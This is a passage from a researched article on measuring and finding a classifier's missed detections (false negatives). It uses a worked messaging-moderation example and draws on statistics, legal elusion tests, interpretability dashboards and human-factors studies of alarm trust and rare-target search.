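| 4 | 14% | 97% | 65% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 97% or less | 60% or less |

The uncorrected figure is always wrong, but it may look more dependable than the corrected one because it hardly varies. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in corrected figures from published research. A study of a test for cervical cancer gave the definitive examination to 122 of 435 women, found no misses, and reported a corrected recall of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single miss would have reduced that to 70%. The corrected recall was much steadier in a heart study with 32 misses. It was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

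The correction also fails if reviewers choose which unflagged items to check. Suppose the service's staff read the 500 messages just below the threshold and find the 35 misses there. Applying that 7% rate to all 9,750 unflagged messages gives 683 misses and a recall of 18%. Searching where misses are likely is a good way to find them, but the results can't replace a random sample.

### Feedback about only one kind of error

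Even an organisation that does no checking of its own hears about some of its classifier's errors. Suppose the messaging service deletes flagged messages and allows appeals. People whose harmless messages were deleted have a reason to complain. Someone who receives a threat that the classifier missed may also complain, but someone who believes a scam doesn't know there is anything to report.

Appeals can also mislead staff about precision, because senders decide which flags the staff see again. If 60 of the 100 people whose messages were wrongly deleted appeal, and 15 of the 150 people who sent harmful messages also appeal, the staff will find that 80% of the deletions they re-examine were wrong, even though the true share among all deletions is 40%.

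In other institutions, turning a case down prevents anyone from learning whether that was a mistake. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of lending and hiring. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. If "will repay" is the positive class, the bank sees its false positives when borrowers default, but it never sees its false negatives, the borrowers it turned away who would have repaid. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a similar problem at child protection hotlines, where the outcome is known only for the reports that staff select for investigation.

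Einhorn and Hogarth analysed this problem in 1978, and Klayman and Ha illustrate it with a university admissions panel. The panel can see which admitted students fail, but to find out whether it wrongly rejects people, it would have to admit some applicants it expects to do badly. Tracking how rejected applicants do elsewhere would not show this reliably, because the rejection itself may affect how they do. If the panel keeps tightening its criteria to exclude the kinds of student who failed, the criteria can become far too strict.

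The messaging service could make the same mistake by raising its threshold whenever people complain. Suppose a small increase removes 50 flags, 35 of them wrong. False positives fall from 100 to 65 and precision rises from 60% to 67.5%, but misses rise from 50 to 65 and recall falls from 75% to 67.5%. The staff receive fewer appeals and conclude that the classifier has improved.

However, one-sided feedback does not always make people's decisions worse. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested how people learn when they see only a selective and biased set of outcomes, and found that their later performance was not impaired. People apparently used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they did not see. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) supports this explanation with three further experiments, in which people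 seemed to remember a case without feedback as having had the outcome they thought most likely.

This is a real objection to the claim that people need feedback on both kinds of error to make good decisions. It is less reassuring for someone who has to estimate recall. A reviewer who remembers every unflagged message as harmless is right about 99.5% of them, which may be good enough for judging the next message. But all 50 of their mistakes are misses, so going by memory they would put the classifier's recall at 100%. The experiments studied people's own decisions, and whether people supervising a classifier fill in outcomes the same way is an open question.

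### A bias-detection tool that hides or shows unreported results

The way an interface presents unflagged items can change how much attention they get. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 16 people who trained machine learning models at a large technology company. They audited two fictional models that rated employees as below, meeting or above requirements. A tool calculated ten performance measures for each combination of sex and ethnicity, such as the share of outstanding Hispanic men whom the model recognised as outstanding. It reported a possible bias whenever a group's result differed significantly from everyone else's.

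Each participant used two versions of the tool, one for each model, and bookmarked measures for further investigation. One version showed all the measures and highlighted the 12 reported ones in yellow. The other listed only the 12 reported measures, and participants had to click on a group's name to see the rest. The researchers told them about this option beforehand.

| | All measures, with highlights | List of reported measures |
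|---|---|---|
| Reported measures bookmarked | 7.31 | 8.19 |
| Unreported measures bookmarked | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| Share of bookmarks that were reported measures | 77.5% | 94.1% |
| Time taken | 7.7 min | 6.6 min |

People bookmarked four times as many unreported measures when they could see them without clicking (p = 0.014). The number of reported measures they bookmarked and the time they took did not differ significantly. Some participants chose unreported measures because the values were extreme, such as a false positive rate of 100%. One looked for especially harmful errors, such as wrongly rating someone as below requirements. The tool's significance test did not account for such harm, so these participants had good reasons to look further.

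The study had no correct answers to compare the bookmarks with, so it doesn't show that highlights help people catch more misses. Some of the extra bookmarks may have been false alarms. The number of unreported measures also varied greatly from person to person (mean 2.25, standard deviation 2.89). The list may have reduced attention to the other measures because they took an extra click, whatever people believed about them.

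Seven participants preferred the highlights, eight preferred the list and one had no preference. Some found it overwhelming to see everything at once. Law and colleagues recommend highlights when there are few measures and overlooking a bias would be serious, and a list when there are many measures and completeness matters less. Neither suits a task like the messaging service's, where there are a great many items and completeness matters. For such tasks, the researchers suggest, but did not test, a list that also includes the most important unreported items.

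### Dashboards for the internal features of AI models

Researchers who study how language models work internally face a similar problem. Many use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to translate a model's internal activity into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually read a dashboard of text passages that activate it. If every passage contains a harmful request, they may call it a "harmful request" feature.

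A dashboard that shows only passages that activate a feature gives researchers only positive tests. If a feature named for harmful requests also responds to cake recipes, some recipes may appear among the passages and show that the name is wrong. A harmful request that fails to activate the feature never appears on the dashboard.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear example in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. One feature responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", which activated its own feature. When they switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at identifying the word's first letter. The information about the letter had moved into the narrower feature, a process they call absorption.

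Absorption happens because training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the model's activity accurately with as few active features as possible. "Short" always begins with S, so one feature can represent both the word and its first letter. Activating a separate "starts with S" feature would add another active feature without improving accuracy. In a simulation, Chanin and colleagues made a general feature occur in 25% of cases and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned a "general" feature that stayed inactive whenever the specific one occurred. This feature had perfect precision but only 80% recall, so a dashboard of its activations would have shown no errors.

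Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. They could detect it because anyone can list words that begin with S without consulting the feature, so they could test the feature on words that should activate it. Listing every deceptive statement would be much harder, yet failures to activate would matter most for features such as one that seems to track deception.

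In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) offer a test that needs no such list. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured what share of the new passages also activated the feature. This share, which they call the feature's sensitivity, is a kind of recall. In one large autoencoder, 1,347 of the features they tested scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

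Only about 6% of the easily interpreted features did badly, but nothing on a normal dashboard would have identified them. Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain the failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Average sensitivity also fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million.

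These figures may be too favourable. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Together, these made up 79% of the features they sampled from the largest autoencoders. Their test also starts from passages that already activate the feature. For example, a language model asked to imitate examples of words beginning with S might never write "short", and the feature could then get a perfect score despite missing that word every time.

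## Sampling unflagged items and showing both error rates

An interface can counter the habit of checking only flagged items by adding some unflagged ones to the reviewer's queue, most simply by picking them at random. At ten seconds per message, reading 500 of the messaging service's 9,750 unflagged messages takes 83 minutes, compared with 27 hours for all of them. The sample can also provide a rough estimate of how many misses remain, provided the calculation corrects for selective checking.

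If a share m of the unflagged items are misses, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no misses is about

(1 − m)ⁿ

The service has 50 misses among its 9,750 unflagged messages, so m is 0.51%. A random sample of 50 has a 77% chance of containing no misses, and a sample of 500 has about an 8% chance. A manager who reads 50 unflagged messages will probably find no harmful ones, even though the classifier misses a quarter of all harmful messages.

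### What a clean sample rules out

A clean sample limits how many misses there can be. If m were large, a clean sample would be unlikely, so the limit is the value of m at which the chance of a clean sample falls to 5%. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = −3.0. For small m, ln(1 − m) is almost exactly −m, so the limit is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n clean checks, a reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in n of the unflagged items are misses.

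The reviewer has read all the flags and knows that 150 are correct. Recall is therefore 150 divided by the sum of 150 and the number of misses.

| Clean sample | Most misses, as a share | Most misses, as a number | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 messages | 6% | 585 | 150/735, or about 20% |
| 500 messages | 0.6% | about 59 | 150/209, or about 72% |

A sample of 50 unflagged messages can contain no harmful ones even if the classifier misses four out of five harmful messages. With such a classifier, a service that samples 50 messages a day and reports each day separately would report no misses about three days in four. Combining ten days gives the sample of 500, as long as neither the classifier nor the messages change much in that time.

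Most samples of 500 unflagged items contain at least one miss. If a sample contains three misses, the best estimate of recall is 72%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 93%.

These calculations assume that the reader makes no mistakes. Suppose the reader recognises every harmful message but also mistakes 1% of the harmless ones for harmful. In a sample of 500, they would report about 2.6 real misses and five false ones, and the service would estimate its recall at about 50% instead of 75%. A second reading of the seven or eight reported misses would correct most of this error with little extra work. If the reader instead overlooks half of the harmful messages, the estimate of misses will be half what it should be, and only a second reading of the whole sample would reveal the error.

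### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have a standard version of this check. Each side in a lawsuit may have to hand over relevant documents, and it often finds them with keyword searches or a classifier. To test the search, someone reads a random sample of the null set, which is all the documents the search didn't select. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article from the law firm Hunton, defines the elusion rate as the fraction of documents in that sample that are relevant.

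In a 2023 case over neck-worn fans, for example, Deal Genius and O2COOL disagreed about whether Deal Genius had handed over all the relevant emails. An agreed order required Deal Genius to run an elusion test. According to the decision, which FindLaw publishes, the null set contained 590,706 documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them and found two more responsive ones.

Two responsive documents in a sample of 2,397 is an elusion rate of 0.08%, which implies about 490 in the whole null set. Because the sample contained only two, the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 1,780. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many responsive documents the search found. Recall would be 99% if it found 50,000, but about 50% if it found 500.

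When the items sought are rare, the elusion rate can therefore be low even if recall is poor. The messaging service's elusion rate is only 0.5%, but a program that flagged nothing would have one of 2%.

Lawyers use the test anyway because measuring recall directly takes so much reading. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) estimates that measuring recall with a margin of five percentage points requires about 400 responsive documents. If 1% of documents are responsive, finding 400 means reading about 40,000. The messaging service has only 200 harmful messages, so it could not collect 400 even by reading everything. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal discovery, describes elusion tests as being used alongside or instead of the older methods, partly because of the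 amount of reading those methods require.

The recall estimate also depends on which documents count as the null set. In the fan case, the law firm Sidley reports, the null set included documents that matched a search term but that Deal Genius's reviewers had judged not responsive. ACEDS's definition covers only documents that nobody was due to review or hand over. Suppose the messaging service's reviewer wrongly clears 24 of the 150 correct flags, as Reviewer A did in the first section. That leaves 126 of the 200 harmful messages flagged, so the classifier and reviewer together have a recall of 63%. A sample of the 9,750 messages that the classifier did not flag cannot include any of the 24, so even a perfect estimate from it would put recall at 126 out of 176, or 72%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends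 also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected.

Finding misses does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. The order in the fan case gave the companies until 20 March 2023 to discuss whether the searches needed changing. After Deal Genius handed over the documents from its sample, neither side raised the test again until a conference on 11 April. In the case Hunton describes, the court decided beforehand that any responsive documents in the sample would go to the other side, which could use them to ask for more. An organisation that samples its own classifier's output could likewise decide in advance how many misses would make it lower the threshold.

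### Checking 50 positives and 50 negatives

Researchers often check an automated detector by reading equal numbers of marked and unmarked items. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models admit failing to solve a puzzle, using a detector that searched for phrases such as "unable to find". Other language models then read 50 responses that the detector had marked as admissions and 50 that it had not, in each of several conditions. On puzzles about finding the shortest path through a grid, this check found no false positives or misses at either of two stages of training.

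If a reviewer finds no errors in 50 marked responses, precision is above 94% by the rule of three, whatever the prevalence. If the reviewer finds no admissions in 50 unmarked responses, fewer than 6% of unmarked responses are admissions by the same rule, but the resulting bound on recall depends on how many responses are unmarked. If the detector marks half of all responses, recall is at least 94%. If it marks one in 20, recall could be as low as 47%. The share of failures that models admitted in the shortest-path puzzles ranged from 0% to 98.6% across 20 training runs, so finding no admissions in 50 unmarked responses is strong evidence about recall in some runs and weak evidence in others.

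In the same study, a person audited the detector by labelling 97 responses from several of the experiments, and the detector agreed on 80. The person accepted every admission the detector had marked, so someone who read only the marked responses would have found none of the 17 disagreements.

### Finding misses and estimating their number

Reviewers who read the 500 messages just below the threshold would find 35 misses, but they couldn't tell how many remain among the other 9,250. If they read 500 unflagged messages chosen at random, they could estimate the total number of misses, though they would find only two or three.

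Stratified sampling serves both purposes. The service divides the unflagged messages into bands by score, takes a random sample from each band, and multiplies each band's share of misses by the number of messages in the band. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of checks to make the estimate as precise as possible. With n checks in total, band s receives

nₛ = n × NₛSₛ / (sum of NS over all bands)

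Here Nₛ is the number of items in the band, and Sₛ measures how much they vary. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message is a miss, Sₛ = √(mₛ(1 − mₛ)), where mₛ is the band's share of misses.

| Band | Messages (N) | Share that are misses (m) | Variation (S) | N × S | Checks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 500 | 7% | 0.255 | 128 | 128 |
| All lower scores | 9,250 | 0.16% | 0.040 | 372 | 372 |

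The last two columns match only because the products happen to total almost exactly 500. The band near the threshold receives a quarter of the checks although it holds a twentieth of the messages. Each miss found there represents about four misses in that band, and each miss found among the lower scores represents about 25.

The next table compares four ways to allocate the 500 checks. The true number of misses is 50, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate of that number.

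| How the service spends 500 checks | Misses found on average | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all unflagged messages | 2.6 | 30 |
| All near the threshold | 35 | No estimate possible |
| Neyman allocation, 128 and 372 | 9.6 | 21 |
| Even split, 250 and 250 | 17.9 | 24 |

Neyman allocation is as precise as a simple random sample of about 970 messages. The even split is slightly less precise but finds nearly twice as many misses, so it may suit a service that wants to remove harmful messages as well as count them.

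Even the best allocation leaves a lot of uncertainty about the lower scores. The 372 messages sampled there have a 54% chance of including none of the 15 misses, in which case the estimate of recall would be about 81%. The formula also requires the share of misses in each band, which is what the service is trying to find out. A small pilot sample can supply rough values, but a pilot of 50 lower-scoring messages would contain no misses 92% of the time. Using that result in the formula would make S zero, and the band would get no further checks.

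*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) avoids this by using the upper limit from the rule of three wherever a pilot finds no errors. In the messaging example, the limit after 50 clean checks is 6%, so the formula would send about 95% of the remaining checks to the lower scores. That is far more than the ideal 74%, but the extra checks go where the service has the least information.

### Directing people to likely errors

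Sorting by score helps reviewers find errors near the threshold, but not the 15 misses further down. Other kinds of advice might help reviewers find those.

Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, tested three ways of suggesting what to check. They asked 48 people without computer science degrees to look for mistakes in a program that sorted online messages by topic (cars, motorcycles, computers or religion). Everyone worked with each kind of suggestion and also without any, and had ten minutes each time with a new set of 200 messages. The program was 85% accurate, so it had misfiled about 30 messages in each set.

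| Messages suggested first | Errors found in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 6.5 |
| Those the program was least confident about | 12.2 |
| Those least like its training messages | 10.3 |
| Those with the fewest informative words | 10.0 |

Choosing the messages with the lowest confidence was also the best way to find errors in most of the simulations that Groce and colleagues ran on other collections of text. For one classifier that was wrong only 3.5% of the time, 63% of the messages chosen this way were misclassified. But the method is almost useless for finding errors the classifier is confident about. One of the hardest to find was a short question about a religious aviation group, which the classifier had confidently filed under computers. Only 9 of 24 people found it when the tool suggested low-confidence messages, compared with 19 of 23 when it suggested messages with few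 informative words. Groce and colleagues propose combining the methods.

The experiment counted all errors alike, and every misfiled message was a false positive for one topic and a miss for another. The results therefore show that suggestions help people find errors, but not whether suggestions narrow the gap between how readily people notice false positives and misses.

The tool also saved work by extending each judgement to similar messages with the same topic. People tested about 55 messages per session, and the tool's inferences raised the total to 117. When it inferred that a topic was right, it was correct 92% of the time. That accuracy would not help the messaging service, where calling every unflagged message harmless is already right 99.5% of the time.

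### Paying people to find misses

Another approach is to let people search wherever they like and pay them for what they find. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried this in *Beat the Machine* (2011) with a classifier that detected hate speech on web pages so that advertisers could avoid those pages. They estimate that less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If the share were 0.1%, and the classifier correctly labeled 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, someone reading random pages would see about 1,000 false positives and one miss in every 20,000 pages.

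Workers on Mechanical Turk received a token payment for submitting web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. They could look anywhere and earned the same for either kind of error, but at first they mostly submitted false positives. Attenberg and colleagues explain that harmless pages wrongly classified as hate speech were much easier to find. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

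The researchers then split the two kinds of error into separate tasks, so that people looking for false negatives could no longer earn money by finding false positives. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so people were paid the most for finding pages it had misclassified with high confidence. They compared the results with a standard check, in which people read equal numbers of pages from each band of scores.

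| Classifier | Errors among pages that players submitted | Errors among pages in the standard check |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | Over 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors that players found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with complete confidence, while the standard check mostly found errors near the threshold. The pages that players found also had enough in common for a new model to learn to classify them, which suggests that the players had found whole types of page that the classifier handled badly.

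The percentages exaggerate how efficient the players were. The system showed them the classifier's decision at once, so they could try many pages and submit only the promising ones, whereas every page in the standard check counted. A fair comparison would use misses found per hour or per dollar. Players also chose their own pages, so researchers cannot estimate recall from their finds.

Later projects also searched for confident mistakes. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes showing workers a simple rule that approximates how a model makes its confident predictions, which gives them a specific claim to challenge. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports on a 2020 public contest that rewarded people for finding images that AI models misclassified.

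### Job adverts where the misses distorted the result

Farahat's study shows what can go wrong when people check only the flagged items. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. Farahat used the labels to estimate the pay premium for remote jobs over similar office jobs. About 95% of the jobs the model labelled remote were remote according to the text, so checking only those labels would have turned up few errors. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote on the site.

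Farahat recalculated the pay gap after correcting one kind of error at a time, treating the employers' own entries as correct. The figures below are his results converted to percentages.

| Label used | Estimated pay gap |
|---|---|
| Employers' entries | 16.2% |
| Language model's labels | 9.0% |
| The same, with false positives removed | 8.0% |
| The same, with misses removed | 16.5% |
| The same number of misses, chosen at random | 13.7% |

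Correcting the misses removed the whole error, while correcting the false positives slightly increased it. About two thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed. It caught short adverts that mentioned remote work at the top but missed long ones that mentioned it once, and the long adverts were for better-paid jobs.

Misses will not always matter this much. Farahat shows that if errors are random and the class is rare, false positives do more damage unless misses far outnumber them. When 3% of items belong to the class and the classifier misses half of those, the damage is equal at about 33 misses per false positive. If the missed items also differ from the caught ones by half the size of the effect under study, that ratio falls to 1.4. Reviewers have to read some unflagged items to tell which situation applies.

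The employers' entries are also an imperfect standard. About half of the adverts that the model missed contained no information about where the work took place, so even a careful reader could not have labelled them correctly from the text. These misses still distorted the pay gap.

Farahat recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged items in every band, starting with a pilot of 150 to 300 and using Neyman's rule to allocate the rest. His own audit covered 650 adverts, including 336 from a group of 28,500 that the model had not flagged and that contained no obvious keywords. None of the 336 was remote, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.9% of that group, or about 250 adverts. The correction raised the estimated pay gap from 9% to about 15%, close to the figure from the employers' entries. However, the 95% interval of roughly 8% to 21% still includes 9%, so the audit was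 too small to prove by itself that the first estimate was wrong.

### Mixing flagged and unflagged items without labels

In Farahat's procedure, readers see flagged and unflagged items in random order and do not know which is which. The messaging service could do the same with a weekly batch of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged messages. The reviewer would answer "Is this harmful?" for each message, and the program would compare the answers with the flags afterwards. Because the flags are hidden, the reviewer could not accept a flag without checking it or skip a message because it was unflagged.

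The evidence that hiding labels improves judgement is indirect. Levy and colleagues' annotators kept a third of the software's wrong marks. Farahat found a related effect when readers judged whether job adverts were for remote work and were not supposed to use the salary. When a person could see the salary, the relationship between pay and their remote labels was about three times as steep as when it was hidden. The interval for that difference almost reached zero, and the person had read only 200 adverts. A language model reading the same adverts showed no such effect.

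Hiding information carelessly can also remove what the reader needs. At first, Farahat deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, and in 6% to 12% of adverts this also deleted the statement that the job was remote. He then masked only the pay amounts.

Unlabelled review removes the help that correct marks give, so it suits a periodic audit better than everyday work. About 60% of the flagged half of the batch would be harmful, so the reviewer would see a harmful message nearly one time in three, compared with one in 50 in the normal queue. Catch rates from the audit may not carry over to routine review because of this difference, and some organisations test that separately with planted items.

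### Showing precision and recall together

Once the service has sampled both flagged and unflagged items, its dashboard should display the results for both equally prominently. Participants in Law and colleagues' study bookmarked fewer of the results they had to click to see, and people may similarly overlook recall if a dashboard prints precision in large type and leaves recall a click away.

The two figures also differ in certainty. Suppose the reviewer has checked every flagged message and a random 500 of the unflagged ones, and found three misses.

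| | What the reviewer checked | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | All 250 flagged messages | 60% | None needed |
| Recall | All flags and 500 of 9,750 unflagged messages | 72% | 47% to 93% |

Without the last column, a manager might conclude that the classifier's recall is better than its precision, although the data are also consistent with recall being much lower. The interval also shows what reviewers would gain from more sampling. They can't read more flagged messages, but each additional unflagged message they read narrows the range for recall.

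But many people misread error figures. In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman tested three displays on 18 people, of whom six were machine learning practitioners, six were trained in mathematics and six were neither. Each person used one display to answer 15 questions, such as which threshold suits a cancer test.

One display was a confusion matrix, a table that counts correct and incorrect decisions, like the one in the first section. Another was an ROC curve, which plots the share of true items caught against the share of other items wrongly flagged, for every threshold. The third, Classee, was a bar chart the researchers designed, with one bar for items that belong to the class and one for items that don't. A horizontal line crosses both bars, with flagged items above it and unflagged items below. Misses are the red part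 of the first bar, below the line, and false positives are the black part of the second bar, above it.

Twelve of the 18 people had trouble with terms such as "false negative", including some of the machine learning practitioners. One found it odd that cancer was the "positive" class. Ten had trouble with the direction of errors, for example confusing false positives with misses. The confusion matrix made this worse because its rows and columns look alike, and people forgot which showed the truth and which showed the classifier's decision. All but one of its users mixed up the two errors. ROC curves show only rates, so people could not see how many items each rate referred to, and some did not notice that this information was missing.

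People seldom answered wrongly once they were used to the bar chart, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. When they saw all three displays at the end, most preferred the bar chart, though four of the six machine learning practitioners preferred a familiar display or wanted to use one alongside the bar chart. Only two people from each background used each display, so Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues treat the numbers as preliminary. The confusions recurred often enough to justify plain labels such as "harmful but not flagged" in place of "false negative".

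The bar chart would need changes for rare items. The messaging service's harmless bar would be 49 times as long as its harmful bar, and the 50 misses would be barely visible. For classifiers with many classes, Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues omit the items that were correctly left unflagged, because they far outnumber all the others. The service could do the same and show only the 150 harmful messages caught, the 50 missed and the 100 harmless ones flagged.

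They also suggest showing uncertainty without error bars by splitting the data into ten parts and drawing a bar for each. If the service split its sample of 500 this way, at least seven of the ten parts would contain no misses, so a manager could see that the recall estimate depends on three messages.

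## How marks and rare errors change the way people search

An organisation can use random samples and dashboards to estimate how many misses there are, but someone still has to recognise each one, and people who read unflagged items overlook some. One reason is that marks draw attention to some places and away from others. Another is that misses are rare, and people who seldom find anything tend to search less and want more evidence before they report something.

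### Trusting flags and trusting silence

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. For a reviewer, compliance means acting on a flag, and reliance means assuming that nothing is there when there is no flag. The reviewer therefore has to doubt a flag to catch a false positive, and doubt an unflagged item to catch a miss.

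In principle, compliance should depend only on how often flags are right, and reliance only on how often unflagged items are harmless. On the messaging service, 60% of flags are right and 99.5% of unflagged messages are harmless. Even a sensible reviewer who judged the classifier accurately would therefore check flags closely, leave most unflagged messages alone, and catch far more false positives than false negatives.

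### Whether false alarms or misses do more harm

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with misses by having 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge. The students pressed a key if the gauge's reading left a permitted range, which took some mental arithmetic to check. One group had no aid, and the others had one that announced these failures aloud. In 80 trials with 40 failures, one aid was perfect, another raised 32 false alarms and missed no failures, and a third missed 32 failures and raised no false alarms. Students knew which kind of error to expect and learned after each trial whether they had been right.

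| | No aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors caught | – | 65% | 95% |
| Correct output wrongly rejected | – | 7% of alarms | 18% of silences |
| Sensitivity (d′) on the gauge task | 3.03 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The students caught more misses than false alarms, the reverse of the usual pattern, as Skitka's students had in a similar task. In both experiments people knew exactly where to look for a miss, and in this one they had at least 18 seconds to find it. Misses were also common, since there was a failure in 32 of the 72 silent trials. People can evidently catch misses well when they expect many of them and need to check only one place.

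False alarms still did more harm to the work as a whole. Students with the false-alarm aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the miss-prone aid, and took twice as long to report failures. They also followed the moving target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, even when their aid was silent. The aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge during those periods. False alarms apparently reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. However, each group had only seven or eight students.

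Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower people's trust in everything the aid does because people notice them at once, whereas they may not notice a miss until the trial ends, if at all. Rice and McCarley proposed the same explanation in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011). They also found that false alarms reduced both kinds of trust, while misses reduced only one.

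Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether the imbalance would persist if both errors were equally easy to see. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures. Before each picture, a red cue predicted a 3 or a green cue predicted none, and after answering, they learned whether they were correct. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but not when only 75% were, although 90% of green cues were right in both cases. Changing the accuracy of green cues had no significant effect on how students responded to red ones.

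A difference in visibility therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear overlooking something more than raising a false alarm, so when they lose any trust in a system, they doubt its all-clears first. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found some support for this in a study of 72 students who could give up two points for a second look at a picture. When the system's "target" and "no target" cues were each right 80% of the time, students rechecked the "no target" cues more often.

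The imbalance does not appear in every experiment. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tried to reproduce it with simulated baggage screening and found no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on accuracy or response time.

If false alarms do make people doubt an aid when it flags nothing, those alarms could help a reviewer find misses by prompting a wider search, as may have happened in the Sandia experiments. Loss of trust therefore explains why a classifier that makes many false positives can lose its users' confidence while its misses attract little notice, but not why people overlook the misses.

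### How rarity affects search

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this with pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

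Trained people show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence from radiologists, airport security officers and drivers. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a study in which researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal workload, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time. But a large study by Gur and colleagues in 2003 found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately radiologists detected disease.

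One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they stop searching too soon. After many pictures without a target, they learn to answer "absent" faster, and Wolfe and colleagues found that they gave up in less than the average time needed to find a target. Kunar cites supporting eye-tracking work by Rich and colleagues, in which people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target.

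People may also apply a stricter criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them and raise fewer false alarms, as a stricter criterion predicts, and look at fewer objects, as early stopping predicts. Later eye-tracking studies also found both problems. People often never looked at a rare target, and when they did, they were more likely to dismiss it.

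A third possibility is that people see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had twenty people look for tools among other objects, and let only ten of them correct their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
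| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections, the differences between the three miss rates were no longer significant. An undo button is therefore worth having wherever people review items quickly. It does not solve the whole problem, though. Kunar cites several later experiments in which people still missed rare targets more often, even after correcting such slips. Fleck and Mitroff also doubt that slips matter much in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan rather than under three seconds.

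Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a newer explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people looked for a T among Ls, and on a quarter of the trials they also reported whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and their minds wandered more when targets were rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, target rarity added little to a model that already included mind wandering.

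Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the only cause, and their response times support that caution. People answered "absent" faster when targets were rare but more slowly when their minds wandered, so mind wandering cannot explain the faster answers.

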